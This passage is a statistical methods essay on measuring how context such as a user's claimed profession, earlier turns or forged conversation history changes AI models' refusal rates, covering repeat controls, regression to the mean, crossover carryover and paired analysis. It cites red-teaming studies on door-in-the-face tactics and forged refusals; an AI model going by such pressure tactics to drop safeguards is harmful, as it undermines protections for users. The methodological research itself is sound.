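A remark about a bridge controls for additional text, but some studies will also need a control for identity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave personas to the models themselves in versions of classic psychology experiments. It acknowledges that having any identity, rather than the two particular personas it used, might have caused a change in refusals, and that testing this would require a name with no traits. In the locksmith's case, the equivalent control is a user who gives only her name between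 the two requests.

The before-and-after comparison is unbalanced because it compares a model's response to a second ask with its response to a first. The repeat control corrects this imbalance. *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)*, a protocol for research on trial guidance, warns of a similar problem in medical trials, where bias can arise when researchers measure one group more often than another.

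However, measuring both groups equally can cause a different bias. The protocol gives the example of a programme that encourages people to walk more by monitoring themselves. If both groups in a trial wear pedometers, the control group also monitors itself, so the trial understates the programme's effect on people without pedometers. Something similar could happen with the lock question if asking again already conveys part of what the introduction conveys, perhaps that the user has a practical need. The introduction would then add less at the second ask, and p11 − p10 would understate its effect on a first ask.

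### Solomon's four groups

Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed. *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?* (McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues, 2011) explains that behavioural scientists began using control groups about a century ago because testing people before a treatment affected their later results. A control group that takes both tests but gets no treatment makes this effect equal between the groups. But the pretest could also change how people respond to the treatment, so in 1949 Solomon proposed adding two groups that skip the pretest.

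| Solomon's groups | Pretest | Treatment | Equivalent for the lock question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretested and treated | Yes | Yes | p11 |
| Pretested only | Yes | No | p10 |
| Treated only | No | Yes | p01 |
| Neither | No | No | p00 |

The first ask is the pretest, the introduction is the treatment, and the last answer is the final test. The repeat control is the group that takes the pretest but gets no treatment.

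Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, recommend setting the pretest scores aside and analysing the final scores as a two-by-two table. The treatment effect is then averaged over the pretested and unpretested groups. In the invented example, this average is −8.5 points, halfway between −10 on the first ask and −7 on the second. The average effect of repetition is +13.5, halfway between +12 for the stranger and +15 for the locksmith. The two averages add up to the before-and-after rise of 5 because each includes half of the interaction. The −8.5 average is a reasonable summary when the interaction is small, but it is not the effect on either ask.

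Solomon's fourth group is unnecessary with a model, provided that the cold question comes with no neutral remark. That group takes its only test at the end of the study, by which time people may have changed for reasons unrelated to the experiment. A model doesn't change this way between sessions unless its developer changes it, so the first answers in both kinds of two-ask conversation already estimate p00. If the refusal rates in these first answers differ between the two kinds of conversation by more than chance allows, the model has changed or something has carried over between sessions.

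Running p00 and p01 alone takes two model replies per request. The full design takes seven if the introduction and the neutral remark have their own turns in the two-ask conversations. Campbell and Stanley thought that Solomon's design might not be worth the effort when the only question is whether the treatment works. Two randomly assigned groups can answer that question without a pretest that could affect the result. This is the between-condition design, which removes the effect of repetition but doesn't measure it.

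A pretest can, in principle, greatly change the measured effect of an intervention. McCambridge and colleagues describe a Norwegian study that trained students to teach their peers about sex. Six months later, among students who had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, 70% of the trained students and 51% of the untrained ones had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among those who had not, the figures were 43% and 52%. The training therefore appeared to raise condom use by 19 percentage points with the pretest and lower it by 9 without it. However, the smallest group had only 49 students, dropout seems to have differed between groups, and the pattern was weaker after twelve months. Across the ten studies in the review, the evidence that pretests change the effects of interventions was weak.

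The people or programs that score the answers can also introduce a difference. Campbell and Stanley warn that essay graders' standards may shift between two tests, and suggest shuffling the essays together so that graders can't tell which came first. For refusals, a judge who reads the whole conversation may score a second answer more strictly or leniently than a first. In Jordan's study, the judges saw only the last request and the response to it.

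### Requests chosen because the model refused them

Requests that the model always answers are of little use for studying whether personalization lowers refusals, so experimenters often make every request once and keep only those the model refused. If they then compare later answers with those first refusals, the refusal rate will probably fall because of regression to the mean, even if nothing has changed.

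Suppose the model refuses half of the requests 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, with no influence from one answer to the next. It refuses 60% of all requests at the first ask. Three quarters of these refusals come from the 90% group, since 45 is three quarters of 60, and one quarter come from the 30% group. When the experimenter asks the refused requests again, the expected refusal rate is

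0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%

The selected set includes only requests that were refused at the first ask, so its refusal rate starts at 100% and appears to fall by 25 points at the second. If the user introduced herself as a locksmith before the second ask, a researcher would wrongly attribute the drop to her introduction.

Campbell and Stanley explain this in terms of luck. People who score very low on a test have usually had some bad luck as well as low ability, and the bad luck doesn't carry over to the next test. The weaker the correlation r between two tests, the further the selected group moves back towards the average. For refusals, if m is the average refusal rate over all requests,

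expected refusal rate at the next ask = m + r(1 − m)

In the example, m is 0.6 and r is 0.375, which again gives 0.75. If the model always gave the same answer to the same request, r would be 1 and there would be no regression.

Real models fall between these cases. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave models the same prompts with five random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got both refusals and compliance with the randomness setting at 0, and 12% to 24% did with it at 1. Some of these changes were errors by the automatic judge. Jordan took requests that models had refused once, excluding the harmful ones, and asked each four more times. The share that got mixed answers ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A looser rule for disputed answers raised every model's share to between 21.8% and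 34.5%.

Most first refusals are therefore stable, and regression may be small in a study that keeps all of them. But personalization is also unlikely to change a model's answer to requests it refuses every time, so experimenters tend to look for borderline requests, where chance matters most. For the benchmark part of the study, Jordan did this by keeping the requests that drew mixed answers. Average compliance with them fell from 42.3% at selection to 23.1% when measured again with nothing changed. Part of the fall may come from scoring, because Jordan ignored answers on which the two judges disagreed when selecting requests, but counted them as non-compliance under the study's main rule. Leaving out these disputed answers, which were 18.3% of the cold answers, would raise the second figure only to about 28%.

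Here the regression was towards more refusal, the opposite of the invented case. The models refused most requests in the pool nearly every time, so if they complied with a request once or twice in four tries, that was probably above their usual rate for it by chance. An experimenter who used 42.3% as the baseline would have concluded that a context with no effect lowered compliance by 19 points.

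The remedy is to use the screening answers only to choose requests, then measure the baseline again. Jordan's main experiment did this with its second cold measurement. Any chance variation in the screening affected which 60 requests entered the study but not their measured refusal rates.

The same problem can return during the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 26 of the 60 requests every time they were asked cold, so Jordan also calculated the door-in-the-face effect without them and found that compliance fell by 13.5 points. But this used the same cold answers to exclude requests and to calculate the baseline. In a stricter version, the first five cold answers decided which requests to exclude and the other five supplied the baseline. Compliance then fell by 12.1 points, and the evidence for the fall was weaker (p = 0.064 instead of 0.014). This check can use existing data if there are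 enough repeated trials to divide in two.

Sometimes the experimenter can calculate how much regression to expect. Jordan took 265 borderline requests for something usable, such as a script or a procedure, and had them rewritten as requests for an explanation of the same topic. In four fresh tries each, the models never refused 263 of the rewritten requests. Some of the originals would also have got through four tries by luck, and the question is how many. If a request drew r refusals in n tries, the calculation treats its refusal rate p as uncertain, with the distribution

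p ~ Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r)

The chance of no refusals in k new tries is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. It is about 28% for a request that drew one refusal in four tries and 12% for one that drew two. Adding up these chances for all the requests gives an expected 29.2 requests with no refusals in the new tries by luck, with a 95% range of 20 to 39.

A cruder bound doesn't need the distribution. A request can't avoid refusal on all four tries more often than on a single try, and the originals avoided refusal on 25.3% of single fresh tries, with an upper limit of 31.0%. Regression could therefore account for at most 82 of the 265, so it can't explain the result. However, Jordan did not test a rewrite that still asked for something usable, so other kinds of rewording might also have reduced refusals.

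### Splitting the results by the first answer

p11 mixes conversations that opened with a refusal and conversations that opened with compliance. Comparing the second answers in these two sets doesn't isolate the effect of the first answer, because the sets contain different mixes of requests. In the invented case with the 90% and 30% groups, 75% of the conversations that open with a refusal contain a request from the 90% group, compared with 12.5% of those that open with compliance. The model would therefore refuse 75% of second requests after a refusal and 37.5% after compliance, even though its first answer has no effect on its second.

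Jordan cites a result of this kind from adversarial tests in several languages, in which the success rate of attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the first response was a refusal. The study describes this as an observational estimate, and the attacks refused early may have been the ones most likely to fail anyway.

Splitting the door-in-the-face conversations by whether the model clearly refused the larger request can be misleading. After a clear refusal, Claude Opus 5's compliance with the final request was 27.0 percentage points higher than in cold trials of the same requests, counting each conversation equally. But it complied only 42.3% of the time after a clear refusal and at least 97.0% of the time otherwise, so refusing appears to have made it less willing. The 42.3% rate and the 27.0-point rise imply a cold compliance rate of only about 15% for these requests, roughly half that of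 the full set. The model had clearly refused the larger version mostly for requests that it was also reluctant to answer in their smaller form.

Even the 27.0-point figure needs some caution, because it includes only conversations in which the model refused the larger request. That request was part of the treatment, and whether the model refused it was a result of the treatment, so the conversations were selected after the treatment had begun. Jordan reports such figures as a check and bases the main conclusions on all the conversations.

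The model gives its first answer before the user introduces herself as a locksmith, so the introduction can't affect that answer. An experimenter can therefore randomly assign conversations to include either the introduction or a neutral remark before the second request, then keep only those that opened with a refusal. Both groups will contain the same mix of requests, apart from chance, and regression to the mean will affect them equally. If the model refuses 75% of second requests after the remark and 65% after the introduction, the 10-point difference is the effect of the introduction on users who have just been refused. This result applies to a mix weighted towards requests that the model often refuses, and it can't be used to predict what would happen if a user introduced herself at the start.

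Comparing conversations that contain the same request can also show the effect of the first answer. They all open with identical input, so if the model hasn't changed in the meantime, only its randomness determines whether the first answer is a refusal, which is as good as assigning the answer at random. This works only for requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. On Jordan's stricter counts, these are a small share of the requests it has refused once.

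## Can counterbalancing remove order effects?

The repeat control measures the effect of asking twice, while counterbalancing, an older remedy, tries to cancel it. The experimenter uses each order of the conditions equally often, so that any effect of being asked second applies equally to both conditions. This works if both conditions influence the next answer in the same way. A user's introduction usually won't meet that requirement, because the model can still read it at the second ask.

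### The two-period crossover

Medical researchers call the simplest version a two-period crossover, or AB/BA design. Half the patients get treatment A and then B, and the other half get B and then A. *Crossover trials*, a textbook chapter, uses headache drugs to explain why both orders are necessary. If every patient took A first, the effect of a change in the weather between the periods could be mistaken for a difference between the drugs. The within-conversation design has the same weakness, because it uses only one order.

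For the lock question, let A be the question with the locksmith's introduction and B the question without it. Five quantities determine the refusal rates:

- μ is the refusal rate for B at a first ask.
- τ is the true difference, A minus B.
- π is the period effect, the change that any second ask brings.
- a is the carryover that A leaves for the next answer.
- b is the carryover that B leaves for the next answer.

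| Order | First ask | Second ask | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | μ + τ | μ + π + a | τ − π − a |
| B, then A | μ | μ + π + τ + b | τ + π + b |

The counterbalanced estimate is the average of the last column:

½[(τ − π − a) + (τ + π + b)] = τ − (a − b)/2

The period effect has opposite signs in the two orders, so it cancels. The carryovers cancel only if a and b are equal. Suppose the model refuses a stranger 50% of the time, the introduction lowers this by 10 points, and any second ask raises it by 12. In the order A then B, the refusal rates are 40% and 62%, so A minus B is −22 points. In the order B then A, they are 50% and 52%, so A minus B is +2 points. Each order alone gives the wrong answer, but the average of the two differences is −10 points, which is the true effect of the introduction.

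Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, prove the same result for cases where the effects differ from person to person and the two groups differ in size. The result holds even if carryover is large, as long as its average is the same after A as after B.

However, Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that a crossover can't easily show whether the requirement holds, because nobody gets A twice or B twice. They use a hypothetical trial of an opioid painkiller to show how misleading the results can be. Patients who take the placebo first carry nothing into the second period. Patients who take the opioid first go into withdrawal when they switch to the placebo, and their pain becomes much worse than if they had never taken the drug. An effective painkiller would therefore appear to increase pain, even though the order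 is perfectly balanced.

Carryover is normally expected to be unequal when one treatment is active and the other is a placebo. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* notes that only patients who take the active treatment first are then likely to be affected. An introduction resembles the active treatment, but its absence is not quite a placebo, because a stranger's first request also leaves the model's answer in the conversation. Refusals and acceptances affect later answers differently. Both a and b could therefore be large, and there is no particular reason to expect them to be equal.

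### An introduction that the user can't take back

Crossover trials suit treatments whose effect "disappears relatively soon after treatment withdrawal", according to *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, but the locksmith can't withdraw her introduction. In the order "with, then without", she introduces herself, asks her question, and then asks it again. The experimenter would record the second answer as "without", but the model still has the introduction in its input.

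The size of the resulting error is easy to work out in a simple case. By the second ask, the model has read the introduction and one earlier request in either order. If it therefore refuses the second ask at the same rate s in both orders, the counterbalanced estimate is

½[(p01 − s) + (s − p00)] = (p01 − p00)/2

Averaging the two orders cancels the rate s but also halves the effect. In the invented example from the repeat control, p00 was 50%, p01 was 40%, and s, the refusal rate on a second ask after an introduction, was 55%. The order "with, then without" gives 40 − 55 = −15 points and the other order gives 55 − 50 = +5, so the average is −5, while the true effect on a first ask is −10. Real errors could be larger or smaller, because a model may react differently to an introduction that comes before its first answer than to one that comes after.

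An experimenter could try to restore the "without" condition by adding something to the conversation or deleting something from it.

| Attempted remedy | What the model still reads before the final question |
|---|---|
| Telling it to ignore the introduction | Everything so far, plus the instruction |
| Adding unrelated turns | Everything so far, plus the unrelated turns |
| Deleting its earlier answer | The introduction and the first question |
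| Deleting the introduction | The first question and the answer it gave to a locksmith |
| Deleting all earlier turns | Nothing |

An instruction to ignore the introduction creates a third condition, because a user who asks the model to forget her profession is different from a user who never mentioned one. The request may also look odd enough to affect the answer. To test whether the instruction works, the experimenter would have to compare the refusal rate after it with p10, the rate when a stranger asks twice, and so would still need the repeat control that the instruction was supposed to make unnecessary.

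Unrelated turns imitate a washout, the gap between treatments in which patients take nothing while the first drug leaves the body. Researchers choose its length on scientific grounds such as the drug's half-life, as *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* explains. But the introduction stays in the conversation, and the model receives it again, word for word, with every new message. Extra turns might dilute its influence, but no known number of turns removes it.

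When stopping treatment is impractical, medical researchers sometimes use an analytic washout, in which they ignore the first outcomes after each switch. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* warns that this requires untestable assumptions about how long carryover lasts. Ho and Min add that even a long washout doesn't undo lasting changes the treatment caused in the patient. In their example, people who take a diabetes drug start exercising more and continue after they stop the drug. Similarly, the introduction may affect the model's first answer, which may then influence its second.

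### What deleting the model's replies changes

Removing the earlier answer can make a real difference. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave four models different amounts of history from real conversations between users and chatbots, then had them answer the later messages. The models received either all the earlier messages and replies, only the user's earlier messages with a short placeholder for each reply, or only the current message.

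With the placeholders, answer quality fell modestly compared with the full history, but the models stayed on topic about as well. With no history, quality fell substantially. In the main experiments, the earlier replies came from the recorded conversations, so the models were mostly continuing from another model's words.

The researchers also looked for cases in which an earlier reply had made a later one worse, for example when the model repeated an invented fact or kept to an old plan after the user had changed it. An automatic judge found this in 104 of 729 responses by GPT-5.2. To test whether the earlier replies were the cause, the researchers took the 96 responses with the three most common faults, replaced every earlier reply with irrelevant text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge then found none of the original faults. Some might have disappeared on any second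 attempt, since the researchers had chosen only responses that had them, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96. The content of the earlier replies seems to matter much more than their length.

These results concern the quality of answers, not refusals. They make it plausible that deleting a refusal would remove much of its influence, but the locksmith's introduction and first question would remain. The replacement text can also influence the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for its "earlier replies", which were irrelevant text that the researchers had inserted. A placeholder might also change how a model responds when the user repeats the question.

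Deleting the introduction while keeping the model's answer has the opposite problem. If the model congratulated the user on her new shop in that answer, it can still infer that she is a locksmith. The experimenter would also have to delete the answer and the first question, because a repeated question carries information too. The input is then identical to a cold request, and the model's refusal rate is p00. Senn, in *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, concludes that adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. For a chatbot, the only washout certain to be adequate is an empty history, which requires a new session and so makes the study a between-condition design.

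### Testing for carryover before choosing the analysis

For many years, medical statisticians used a trial's own data to decide whether carryover was a problem. This method is called the two-stage procedure, or Grizzle's procedure, after a 1965 paper by the statistician James Grizzle. The statistician first adds each patient's two results. Every patient gets both treatments and is measured in both periods, so the average total is 2μ + τ + π + a for one order and 2μ + τ + π + b for the other. The difference is a − b, the unequal carryover. If it is statistically significant, usually at the 10% level, the statistician discards the second period and compares only the first results. Otherwise, the statistician uses both periods.

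Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the two-stage procedure produces too many false positives and confidence intervals that are too narrow. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, with no treatment effect and no carryover. At the 5% level, about 50 trials should show a treatment effect by chance. Using both periods in every trial gave 50 false positives, and using only the first period gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test wrongly detected carryover in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then produced a false treatment effect.

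The reason is that both tests use the first-period results. If one group happens to contain sicker patients, its totals will be worse, which looks like carryover. The statistician then switches to the first-period comparison, which is the analysis most vulnerable to that imbalance. Comparing each patient with themselves would have removed it. With equal variances in the two periods, and a correlation of ρ between a patient's two results, the correlation between the two test statistics is approximately

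√((1 + ρ)/2)

Senn set ρ to 0.7 in his simulation. The formula gives 0.92 for that value, which matches his simulated result. If a patient's two results were uncorrelated, the formula would still give 0.71.

Freeman's own replacement was a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve. In a comment on Senn's article, Grieve writes that he now sees a major flaw in his approach. It treats carryover and the treatment effect as independent, although carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the effect that caused it. That expectation is reasonable when carryover comes from the remains of a drug. But in a chat, carryover can also come from the model's earlier refusal, and there is no reason to expect the refusal to have less influence than the introduction.

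Senn advises never using the two-stage procedure and instead justifying a crossover with biology and pharmacology. But Senn complains in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* that the procedure was still in use more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. *Recommendations for a Complete Reporting of Statistical Methods in Veterinary Pharmacology* still mentions discarding the second period as a possible response to unequal carryover.

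*Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) calculates how much carryover would make separate groups preferable to a crossover. It concludes that in many situations the carryover would have to be substantial, which is unlikely. But that conclusion concerns drugs for chronic disease, whose effects can fade between periods.

Liu and Zhang examined the two-stage procedure with data from a survey experiment. Respondents gave their views on spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", in random order, on a three-point scale. At the survey's sample size, a treatment effect had to be at least 0.20 points to be detected with 80% power from the first period alone, while a difference in carryover had to be at least 0.34 points. The procedure's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 92.4% of the time when carryover was equal, but only 43.3% of the time when it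 differed by 0.19 points. A study large enough to detect unequal carryover reliably would usually be large enough to detect the treatment effect from the first period alone.

A refusal study has the same problem. With 100 conversations in each order, refusal rates near 50% and unrelated answers within each conversation, the test would fail to detect a 20-point difference in carryover about half the time. That difference would shift the counterbalanced estimate by 10 points, as much as the introduction's effect in the example. A non-significant result therefore doesn't justify combining the two asks.

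Liu and Zhang recommend reporting how large the difference in carryover would have to be to make a significant result non-significant. As a multiple of the combined estimate, the threshold is

2(1 − 1.96/|t|)

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. If t is 6, the difference would have to be at least 1.35 times the estimate. Across eight papers that they reanalysed, the threshold averaged 1.17 and the estimated difference only 0.35, so they still endorse within-subject designs. In the locksmith example, the difference is twice the estimate, and it works in the opposite direction, making the effect look too small. Experience with survey respondents is therefore a poor guide to a conversation in which the introduction remains visible.

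An experimenter can safely use only the first asks, provided they decide to do so before seeing the results. This gives the between-condition comparison, p01 − p00. Medical researchers were reluctant to discard the second period because patients are scarce, but an experimenter testing a chatbot can get more data by opening more sessions.

### Several requests in one session

Counterbalancing is more useful when a session contains several different requests and no condition has to be withdrawn. Suppose a user asks a model in one conversation how to open a lock, silence an alarm, open a safe, and get into a car, and an experimenter wants to know which request the model refuses most often. If the alarm question always came right after the lock question, its refusal rate would include the lock question's effect.

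A Latin square uses as many orders as there are requests, and each request appears once in each order and once in each position. The simplest way to build one is to list the four requests, then form each new order by moving the first request of the previous order to the end. But the alarm question then comes directly after the lock question in three of the four orders, so any carryover from the lock question mostly affects responses to the alarm question.

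A Williams design is a Latin square, or a pair of them, in which every request also comes directly after every other request equally often. For four requests, one square is enough:

| Session type | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lock | Alarm | Car | Safe |
| 2 | Alarm | Safe | Lock | Car |
| 3 | Safe | Car | Alarm | Lock |
| 4 | Car | Lock | Safe | Alarm |

Each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of adjacent requests, such as lock then alarm, occurs exactly once. With an odd number of requests, the design needs two squares, so three requests require six orders.

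Suppose that the lock question raises the refusal rate of the next request by 20 points, and that the others have no carryover. In the simple square, the alarm's average refusal rate would be 15 points too high, and the other averages would be correct. In the Williams design, the alarm, car and safe averages would each be 5 points too high. Comparisons among those three would be correct, but comparisons with the lock would be off by 5 points, because the lock question never follows itself. More generally, with n requests, the estimated difference between two of them is

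τ − (a − b)/n

where a and b are the carryovers they leave. With n = 2, this is the crossover formula again. Williams designs therefore reduce the bias from unequal carryover without eliminating it in the simple averages. Because every pair of neighbours occurs, though, a regression can estimate the carryovers and subtract them.

This calculation assumes that only the immediately preceding request influences each response. *Definitions with a Crossover Design*, from a Penn State statistics course, explains that researchers usually ignore longer carryover, partly because designs that could separate it from the treatment effects are too cumbersome. The assumption is riskier for a chatbot, which reads the whole conversation each time it responds.

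A simple alternative is to draw a new random order for every session. Over many sessions, this balances each request's position, its neighbours and the longer sequence of requests before it, although small samples can be uneven by chance. Four requests have only 24 possible orders, so an experimenter could also run every order equally often. Neither method removes the bias from unequal carryover. With random ordering, the expected bias from the immediately preceding request is the same as in a Williams design.

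The same methods can balance several user profiles if each profile belongs to a different person. For example, a model might answer messages from a hardware shop's customers in one long session, where each message includes a line about its sender. A locksmith's message can come before or after an office worker's without contradicting it. If one user claimed to be a locksmith and later an office worker, the contradiction would give the model new information, and changing the order of the claims would not remove the contradiction.

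In all these cases, the result is the average refusal rate within a session of several requests. Only the first position gives the refusal rate for a request with no others before it.

### One trial per session or many

Experimenters who don't need a sequence can avoid these problems by using a new session for every trial. MacBehaviour, a 2024 package by Duan and colleagues, can run trials this way or put several in one conversation. They recommend several trials per conversation for strict replications of human experiments and for studies of how earlier trials affect later ones. Their first validation study gave a model 32 sentences in one conversation. The package can shuffle the items, but earlier sentences and completions remain in the model's input.

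*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* shows how much the choice of design can matter. Models rated how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and were asked in three ways. In the first, the model rated each amount in an independent call. In the second, the prompt also contained the model's earlier trials and answers. In the third, the model rated all the amounts together in a list.

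They described the ratings with a power function, in which the strength of feeling is proportional to the amount of money raised to an exponent ρ (unrelated to the correlation above). Ten times the money produces ten times the feeling if ρ is 1, but only about 1.6 times the feeling if ρ is 0.2. They ran all three versions with two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5.

| How the model gave its ratings | ρ for gambling outcomes | ρ for stock prices |
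|---|---|---|
| One amount per call | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| With earlier trials in the prompt | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All amounts in one list | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

Trial order varied at random between the 30 simulated participants in each condition, so a fixed order can't explain the higher exponents in the second row. Randomization prevented any particular amount from always appearing late, but it did not recover the ratings that the models gave to isolated amounts. The models could still compare each amount with earlier ones, whatever the order. Similarly, averaging refusal rates over many random orders could give a precise estimate that doesn't apply to a user who asks only one question.

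The evidence is indirect because these are ratings, not refusals. The earlier trials were also in a single user message rather than a real conversation, and they made the prompt longer. The researchers doubt that length alone would make the ratings more linear.

Putting earlier trials in the prompt also made the simulated participants less alike. Some gave ratings almost proportional to the amount, while others gave nearly the same strong rating to every gain. Early answers may have set a pattern that later answers followed. If refusals behave this way, 40 answers from one session contain much less information than 40 from separate sessions, and treating the single-session answers as independent will make confidence intervals too narrow.

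## How much precision does pairing add, and does it need a single conversation?

Matched pairs make a comparison more precise because they remove the differences between requests, which can be large. The gain is easy to calculate, and it doesn't depend on putting both responses in one conversation.

### Paired and unpaired errors

Suppose the experimenter sends n requests without the introduction and n different requests with it. The variance of the difference between the two refusal rates is

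V(unpaired) = [p00(1 − p00) + p01(1 − p01)] / n

The square root of this is the standard error, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Now suppose both conditions use the same n requests. Each pair scores +1 if the model refuses only the stranger, −1 if it refuses only the locksmith, and 0 if it refuses both or neither. Let b be the number of pairs that score +1 and c the number that score −1. The average score, (b − c)/n, is the fall in the refusal rate. The average squared score is (b + c)/n, so the scores have a variance of (b + c)/n − (b − c)²/n². Dividing by n gives the variance of their average:

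V(paired) = [b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n²

An experimenter who collects matched pairs but uses the first formula gets the right difference and, usually, an error that is too large.

McNemar's test uses only b and c. If the introduction makes no difference, a discordant pair is equally likely to be of either kind, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c coin tosses. With b = 25 and c = 10, a split at least this uneven has a probability of 1.7%. For larger counts, a common shortcut is to compare (b − c)²/(b + c) with 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. In this example, the statistic is 6.4. The test ignores the pairs that agree, so its result is the same whether the 35 discordant pairs came from 100 requests or from 10,000. But the refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points in the first case and by 0.15 in the second, so studies should report the estimated difference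 along with the test result.

### Where the gain comes from

If single responses have the same variance σ² in both conditions, and the two responses in a pair have correlation r, the variances become

V(unpaired) = 2σ²/n and V(paired) = 2σ²(1 − r)/n

Pairing therefore gives the same precision as an unpaired sample 1/(1 − r) times as large, where r is the correlation between paired outcomes. A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the sample, and a correlation of 0.8 to multiplying it by five. Pairing adds no precision if r is zero and reduces it if r is negative.

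The correlation comes from the differences between requests. Suppose the invented model from earlier refuses half of its requests 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, and the condition has no effect. The average refusal rate is 60%, so a single response to a randomly chosen request has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.09 comes from the difference between the two kinds of request, and the other 0.15 is the randomness of individual responses within each kind. Pairing removes only the 0.09. The correlation is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, so pairing gives the same precision as an unpaired sample 1.6 times as large.

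Pairing removes variation between requests, so it would add no precision if the model had a 60% chance of refusing each request. If the model instead always refused 60% of requests and never refused the rest, all the variance would be between requests, and the paired comparison would have no error.

Pairing also reduces the number of requests an experimenter has to write. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 50% to 40% at the 5% level requires about 385 requests per condition, or 770 in total, if the two conditions use different requests. If each request is used in both conditions and the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.4, about 230 requests are enough.

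### The gain in 3R-Bench

The counts that Yang and colleagues published for 3R-Bench, their set of computer security questions, are enough to calculate the gain in real data. Their main comparison has 400 matched pairs, each with one response after forged refusals and one after forged acceptances. The outcome is full compliance instead of refusal, but the arithmetic is the same. In 106 pairs the model complied fully only after the acceptances, and in 13 only after the refusals. The difference is 93/400, or 23.25 points, and its paired variance is

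(119 − 93²/400) / 400² = 0.00061

The standard error is therefore about 2.5 points, compared with 3.2 points if the two sets of responses are treated as independent. The ratio of the variances is 1.63, so pairing gave the same precision as an unpaired sample about 1.6 times as large. The correlation within pairs was 0.40. Both responses in a pair come from the same model and answer the same question, so some of the gain comes from removing differences between models.

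The same calculation for two other comparisons in the study shows how much the gain can vary. Both involve dialogues in which the user asks for help in stages.

| Comparison | Pairs | Changes each way | Difference | Paired error | Unpaired error | Worth a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After refusals or after acceptances | 400 | 106 and 13 | 23.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 times as large |
| Cold or after a staged dialogue | 600 | 147 and 45 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 times as large |
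| Staged dialogue with two different endings | 600 | 45 and 26 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 times as large |

The two conditions in the last row differ only in a phrase in the user's final message, where the user says either that an earlier demonstration has been reviewed or that it doesn't work. The models therefore tended to treat a given question alike in both conditions, and the correlation was 0.76. The difference of 3.2 points is more than twice its paired error but only slightly larger than its unpaired error, so an unpaired comparison would probably have missed it. Pairing could similarly help personalization studies that add a single sentence to a prompt.

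A result with a small standard error may not hold elsewhere. When Yang and colleagues repeated the last comparison with 20 questions and five models, the difference was 9.7 points in the opposite direction.

The errors in the table are also too small. The formulas assume that the pairs are unrelated, but the 400 pairs contain only 50 questions, each put to eight models, and a question that is unusually sensitive to forged history may be so in several models. Yang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole questions, and their 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.75 points implies a standard error of about 3.3 instead of 2.5. The 400 pairs therefore carried about as much information as 230 unrelated ones. Accounting for the repeated questions would also increase the unpaired error, perhaps by even more, because the eight models may share a general tendency to refuse a question, which pairing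 removes. Only the ratio of the two errors illustrates the gain from pairing, and it is approximate.

Yang and colleagues ran every trial in an isolated session, so a model that answered a question after forged refusals had no record of its answer to the same question after forged acceptances. The correlation of 0.40 therefore comes from using the same questions and models, not from a shared conversation. An experimenter who asks the lock question as a stranger in one session and as a locksmith in another also gains this precision. Asking both times in one conversation wouldn't reduce the number of replies needed, since each request still needs two scored answers.

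### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Getting both responses in the same conversation can make them more alike, which reduces the standard error further. But if they are alike because the model is repeating itself, the smaller standard error is misleading.

In this invented example, the introduction lowers the refusal rate by 15 points when a user asks once. An experimenter tests 100 requests in both designs. In the single conversation, the model tends to stick to its first answer, whatever the user says between the two requests.

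| | Separate sessions | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Refused only without the introduction | 25 | 8 |
| Refused only with the introduction | 10 | 3 |
| Fall in refusal rate | 15 points | 5 points |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 95% interval | 3.8 to 26.2 | −1.4 to 11.4 |

The conversation's confidence interval excludes the true effect on a first ask, even though its standard error is so small that the experimenter would need about three times as many requests to match it with separate sessions. The interval also includes zero, and McNemar's test gives p = 0.23, so the experimenter might report that personalization has no clear effect and cite the small standard error as evidence that the study was sensitive enough to find one.

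If the model refuses 50 of the 100 cold requests, the correlation within pairs is 0.31 in the separate sessions and 0.78 in the conversation. By the formula 1/(1 − r), pairing within the conversation would be equivalent to making the sample 4.6 times as large. The formula is correct about the variance, but it doesn't separate similarity that comes from repeating the request from similarity that comes from the model having its previous answer in context.

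Adding requests makes the problem worse. With 1,000 requests and the same proportions, the conversation's interval would be 3.0 to 7.0 points, even further from 15. Liu and Zhang prove this more generally for experiments in which each person receives two treatments in random order. If the treatments leave unequal carryover, then as the sample grows, the interval from the combined data narrows around the wrong value and the chance that it contains the true effect falls towards zero.

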